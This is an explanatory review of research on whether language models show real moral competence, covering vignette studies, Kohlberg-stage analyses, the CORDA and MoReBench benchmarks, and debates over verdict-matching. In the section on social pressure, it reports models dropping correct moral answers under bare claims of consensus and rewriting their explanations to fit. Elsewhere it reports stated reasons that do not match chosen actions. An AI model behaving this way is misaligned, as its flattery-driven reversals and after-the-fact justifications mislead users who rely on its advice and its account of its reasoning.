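Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can find the morally relevant facts in a story. Their first experiment used 12 short stories from four published sources, including Moral Stories. Six models and 22 members of the public listed the morally relevant features of a story, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. The researchers picked the best human answer to each story. A separate group of 590 people, who were not told to look for AI, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

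The second experiment used 12 unpublished vignettes. The researchers removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, again using the best one for each vignette, and recruited 586 new assessors.

They analysed the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score *b* relative to the human answers. The estimated chance that an assessor prefers the system's answer is

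1 / (1 + e^(−b))

so a score of 0 means 50%. The table converts the published scores for identifying relevant features. A dash means that the difference from the human answers was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
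| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the published vignettes, no model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o's were better on four. On the new vignettes, three models were worse at identifying relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them, but no model differed significantly from the human answers in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

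The differences are modest, though Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Even Claude's answers would win about four comparisons in ten against hand-picked human ones. Unlike the old vignettes, the new ones contained irrelevant details, used more neutral language and could not have been in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show which change hurt the models. The assessors also differed, with most living in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second.

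The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's. Ordinary people may be just as good at this task, or the assessors may have been unable to recognise better moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style could have influenced the assessors. If so, style could have affected the models' results as well.

### What one-line norm items leave out

The experiment still reveals a weakness in most tests of social norms. Kilov and colleagues describe how the writer of a vignette does part of the reader's work by keeping the details that matter, cutting the rest, using words such as "steal" that already imply a judgement, and often ending with an explicit choice. Readers also assume, as Grice's theory predicts, that a writer mentions a detail because it is relevant.

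One-line items from Social Chemistry 101 go furthest in giving a model only the details that matter. In "running a blender at 5am", the time is the only detail, so the model doesn't have to work out that it matters. "Punching a friend who stole from me" states only the violence, the friendship and the theft. A model could judge both items correctly and still overlook the time in a page-long account of someone's morning that also covered her new job, the recipe and the colour of the blender.

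High scores on such items therefore show that a model can judge facts that someone else has selected. People asking for advice may not know which facts are relevant, and may leave out the most important one. A better test would also place the same norm in a longer story and compare scores on the two versions. A model that did well only on the short version could apply the norm to selected facts but would have trouble recognizing when it applies.

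### Mature reasons and "moral ventriloquism"

Asking models for their reasons may not solve the problem, because models can also learn what good reasons sound like. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, call this moral ventriloquism. They suggest that training models to give acceptable answers teaches them the language of mature moral thought without the reasoning behind it.

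Researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Another model sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason from punishment and self-interest, at the middle stages from social expectations and rules, and at the highest from abstract principles.

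| Stages | Typical reasons | Models' answers | Typical human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment, self-interest | 1% | about 15% |
| 3–4 | Social expectations, rules | 13% | about 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles | 86% | about 20% |

Models of all sizes mostly gave reasons from the highest stages, and telling them to reason step by step made no significant difference. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues argue that real reasoning would vary more with the problem and would resemble the human distribution.

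This inference is weak, because a model trained on philosophy books can produce arguments from principles without first going through the stages of childhood. Two answers at the same stage can also contain quite different arguments, one about a patient's right to the truth and another about the number of lives at stake. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward in training.

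Kasat and colleagues also found that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, justified their choices with reasons from Kohlberg's highest stages while making choices that the researchers considered typical of stages 3 and 4. If a model's reasons support a different action from the one it chooses, they can't explain the choice. A mismatch in stages doesn't prove such a contradiction, though, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Someone can use reasons from any stage to defend either stealing the drug in the Heinz dilemma or not stealing it. Most models' reasons and choices were broadly consistent, and the researchers say that establishing their hypothesis would require evidence about what happens inside the models.

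### When a prescribed principle requires harm

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, looked for contradictions more directly by telling models which principles to apply. For each of the benchmark's 90 dilemmas, models chose an action without guidance and then again with a ranked list of rules, such as minimising harm to humans first and harm to robots second. The researchers checked whether the choice followed the ranking.

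The ten models, all small or medium-sized, followed it selectively. When they could save five people by pulling a lever that diverted a trolley towards one person, all ten did so in over 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of runs, even when the rules put minimising total harm first. In a case where a surgeon could kill one healthy patient to save five others, most models let the five die.

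Depending on the model, between 14.0% and 27.4% of cases were "uncorrectable", meaning the model chose the wrong action under the ranking both with and without the instructions. Singh and colleagues attribute much of this to safety training, which they think teaches models to avoid anything resembling direct harm, whatever principle the prompt prescribes.

In one example, a model cited the prescribed principle to justify violating it. Command-R 7B was told to put human safety first and had to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots in a fire. It chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, arguing that they could help in future rescues and that this "prioritises human life over robot destruction". Harm avoidance can't explain this error, because the model chose the more violent action. The model is small and may have lost track of the problem.

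A model can fail to follow a ranking and still be morally competent. A morally competent person might refuse to push a stranger off a bridge regardless of instructions, and many people distinguish between diverting a threat and using someone's body to stop it. The models' behaviour could be evidence that they respond to this distinction. CORDA measures whether a user can control a model's moral priorities, and its results count against competence mainly when a model accepts a principle and then misapplies it. *Position* (2026), which argues that evaluations miss half of the picture, makes the related point that researchers more often test which values models express than whether models can work out what those values require in practice.

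### Moral verdicts under social pressure

A verdict based on relevant considerations should change in response to a good argument, but not merely because someone claims that others disagree. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, on factual and moral questions. They added claims that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any argument for it. Some claims supported the answer in the dataset and others opposed it.

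They calculated

A = share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure / share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure

A value above 1 means pressure helps more often than it harms. The average was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. On the moral questions, models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions.

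The result for moral questions has a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models' average accuracy on these two-option questions was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, the answers marked "right" are a random half. Pressure against the first answer counts as misleading for that half and helpful for the other, but there is no reason for it to work better on either. So A would be close to 1 even if the model had firm and sensible moral views that the labels didn't reflect.

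GPT-4o's accuracy of 48.6% is suspiciously low. In Huang, Kwak and An's pilot, it was one of the models that scored between 67% and 84% on everyday items from the same source, ETHICS. Kim and Flanigan rewrote four kinds of ETHICS items as two-option questions, and some of the difficulty may come from this conversion.

The rate at which the models changed their answers is more informative because it depends less on correct labels. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its "right" moral answers under strong pressure, and 34.1% when the researchers asked it to reason first. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% without being asked to reason first. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's opinions reduced the average across the nine models from 37.1% to 16.3%, but reduced helpful corrections about as much.

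The researchers also examined 500 written explanations from cases where a model had changed its answer under misleading pressure. In 82% of the moral cases, the reasoning had shifted to support the suggested answer. In another 16%, the reasoning still supported the original answer, but the model gave the suggested one. These classifications again depend on the labels. Still, an explanation that changes to fit whatever answer is suggested is poor evidence of why the model gave its first answer.

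### MoReBench and the case for the models

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about a dilemma, not just which side they choose. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, 500 of them public, each with a list of criteria written by human experts. A criterion might require the analysis to consider how a decision affects a dependent relative. The criteria have different weights, and some describe faults to avoid. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges whether the analysis meets each criterion.

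Leading models scored about 60% to 75%, which suggested that they often overlook important considerations. In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, which reported less favourable results. Their reply makes three arguments.

The first is that the comparison was unfair. The human experts had to list everything a good analysis might mention, whereas the models had to write one analysis, which leaves things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task of writing criteria, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' criteria covered in 100 dilemmas.

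| Model | Coverage when writing criteria | Score when writing an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This supports the claim that models can name most of the considerations that experts name. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either this ability is common even among weak models, or broad, generic lists are enough to match most of the experts' points. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the experts' criteria with a list that a model wrote for a different dilemma. If that list also covered 70% or 80% of the criteria, the high figures would be little evidence that models understand the case.

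Second, Zhu and Lazar argue that the models listed criteria the experts had missed. They compared the experts' lists with those of 11 models on a sample of 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts. Summed over these comparisons, 5,748 criteria appeared only on the models' lists and 2,542 only on the experts', a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

Most of this surplus concerns how to present an analysis, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. On consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models listed 1,448 unique criteria and the experts listed 1,330, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. The models did roughly as well as the experts on these subjects, which is still a favourable result. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the other items may not be moral considerations at all.

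Their third argument is that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

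Some of the original criteria combined several demands, so an answer could make the main point and still fail. But more general criteria are also easier to meet. Suppose an expert's criterion, "Notes that the sister would lose her home if he stopped paying the rent," were rewritten as "Considers the effects on family members." An answer that overlooked the sister's home could then pass by mentioning that his parents might be upset. The new criteria also separate models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on them and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%.

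### Which criticisms the reply answers

Zhu and Lazar show that the original scores are weak evidence of poor moral reasoning. The scores depend on how the experts worded their criteria. No human wrote analyses under the same conditions, so we don't know whether a thoughtful person would score above or below 70%.

The reply provides less evidence that models weigh considerations well. A list can include a promise and a medical emergency without showing that the emergency matters more. Zhu and Lazar think their results show that even small models can weigh considerations, but say the method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

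The reply also doesn't meet the objection that tests make the relevant facts too obvious, because these dilemmas are carefully prepared too. Nor does it show whether irrelevant changes alter the verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which unrelated emotional content shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also say they haven't settled whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Their results therefore strengthen the case for moral performance and moral knowledge more than for moral competence.

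### Does matching human verdicts show competence?

Most evaluations check whether a model agrees with people about prepared scenarios, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*. The argument that such agreement doesn't establish competence has three premises:

1. A morally competent model bases its verdicts on morally relevant considerations.
2. A model can match human verdicts by other means, such as recalling similar cases or reacting to particular words.
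3. The usual tests don't rule out these other means.

A high score on the usual tests therefore doesn't establish competence. The first premise is a definition, and a table of memorised answers is enough to prove the second. The third is true of public datasets with one-line items, but less true of new cases in which researchers vary relevant and irrelevant details.

A high score is still some evidence of competence, but the choice of test matters more than the score. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to be competent or an imitator. If a competent model would pass a familiar test 95% of the time and an imitator 90%, a pass raises the probability of competence only from 50% to 51%. If the test instead used new cases and swapped details, and a competent model would still pass 95% of the time but an imitator only 30%, a pass would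 raise the probability to 76%.

Kilov and colleagues add that matching people isn't always desirable. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A model that perfectly predicted moral opinions, as Delphi's developers intended, would likewise copy the public's prejudices.

One objection is that this standard is unfair because people also invent reasons after the fact. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that automatic emotional reactions drive most moral judgements. On this view, someone feels that an act is wrong and then looks for an explanation. If people can be competent despite this, language models' unreliable explanations don't show that they are incompetent.

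The objection is right about explanations, but competence is defined by what a verdict is based on, not by how someone explains it afterwards. A person who is immediately horrified at seeing a child hit is responding to the child's pain, even if they later explain their reaction badly. They would have reacted differently if the child had been acting in a play. Researchers can test models the same way, by changing the facts and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. Such tests are better evidence of competence than stated reasons, for both people and models.

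Another objection is that users need good answers, whatever produces them. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models give more sensible moral answers than most people would. Models also decide which requests to answer for millions of users, and the essay treats this as evidence of real skill in a certain kind of moral reasoning. For a narrow task with a written policy, such as sorting reported posts, an operator can check a random sample of decisions and may not need to know how the model reached them.

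For open-ended advice, performance is harder to measure. Nobody checks most of the answers, and people may prefer an answer because it sounds wise. A model that made no errors in 1,000 test cases could still have an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million conversations, and even that limit holds only if the test cases resembled those conversations. Haas and colleagues' case for competence is therefore practical. They expect it to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, including in situations no test covered, and they think such evidence is necessary before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs for transplant.
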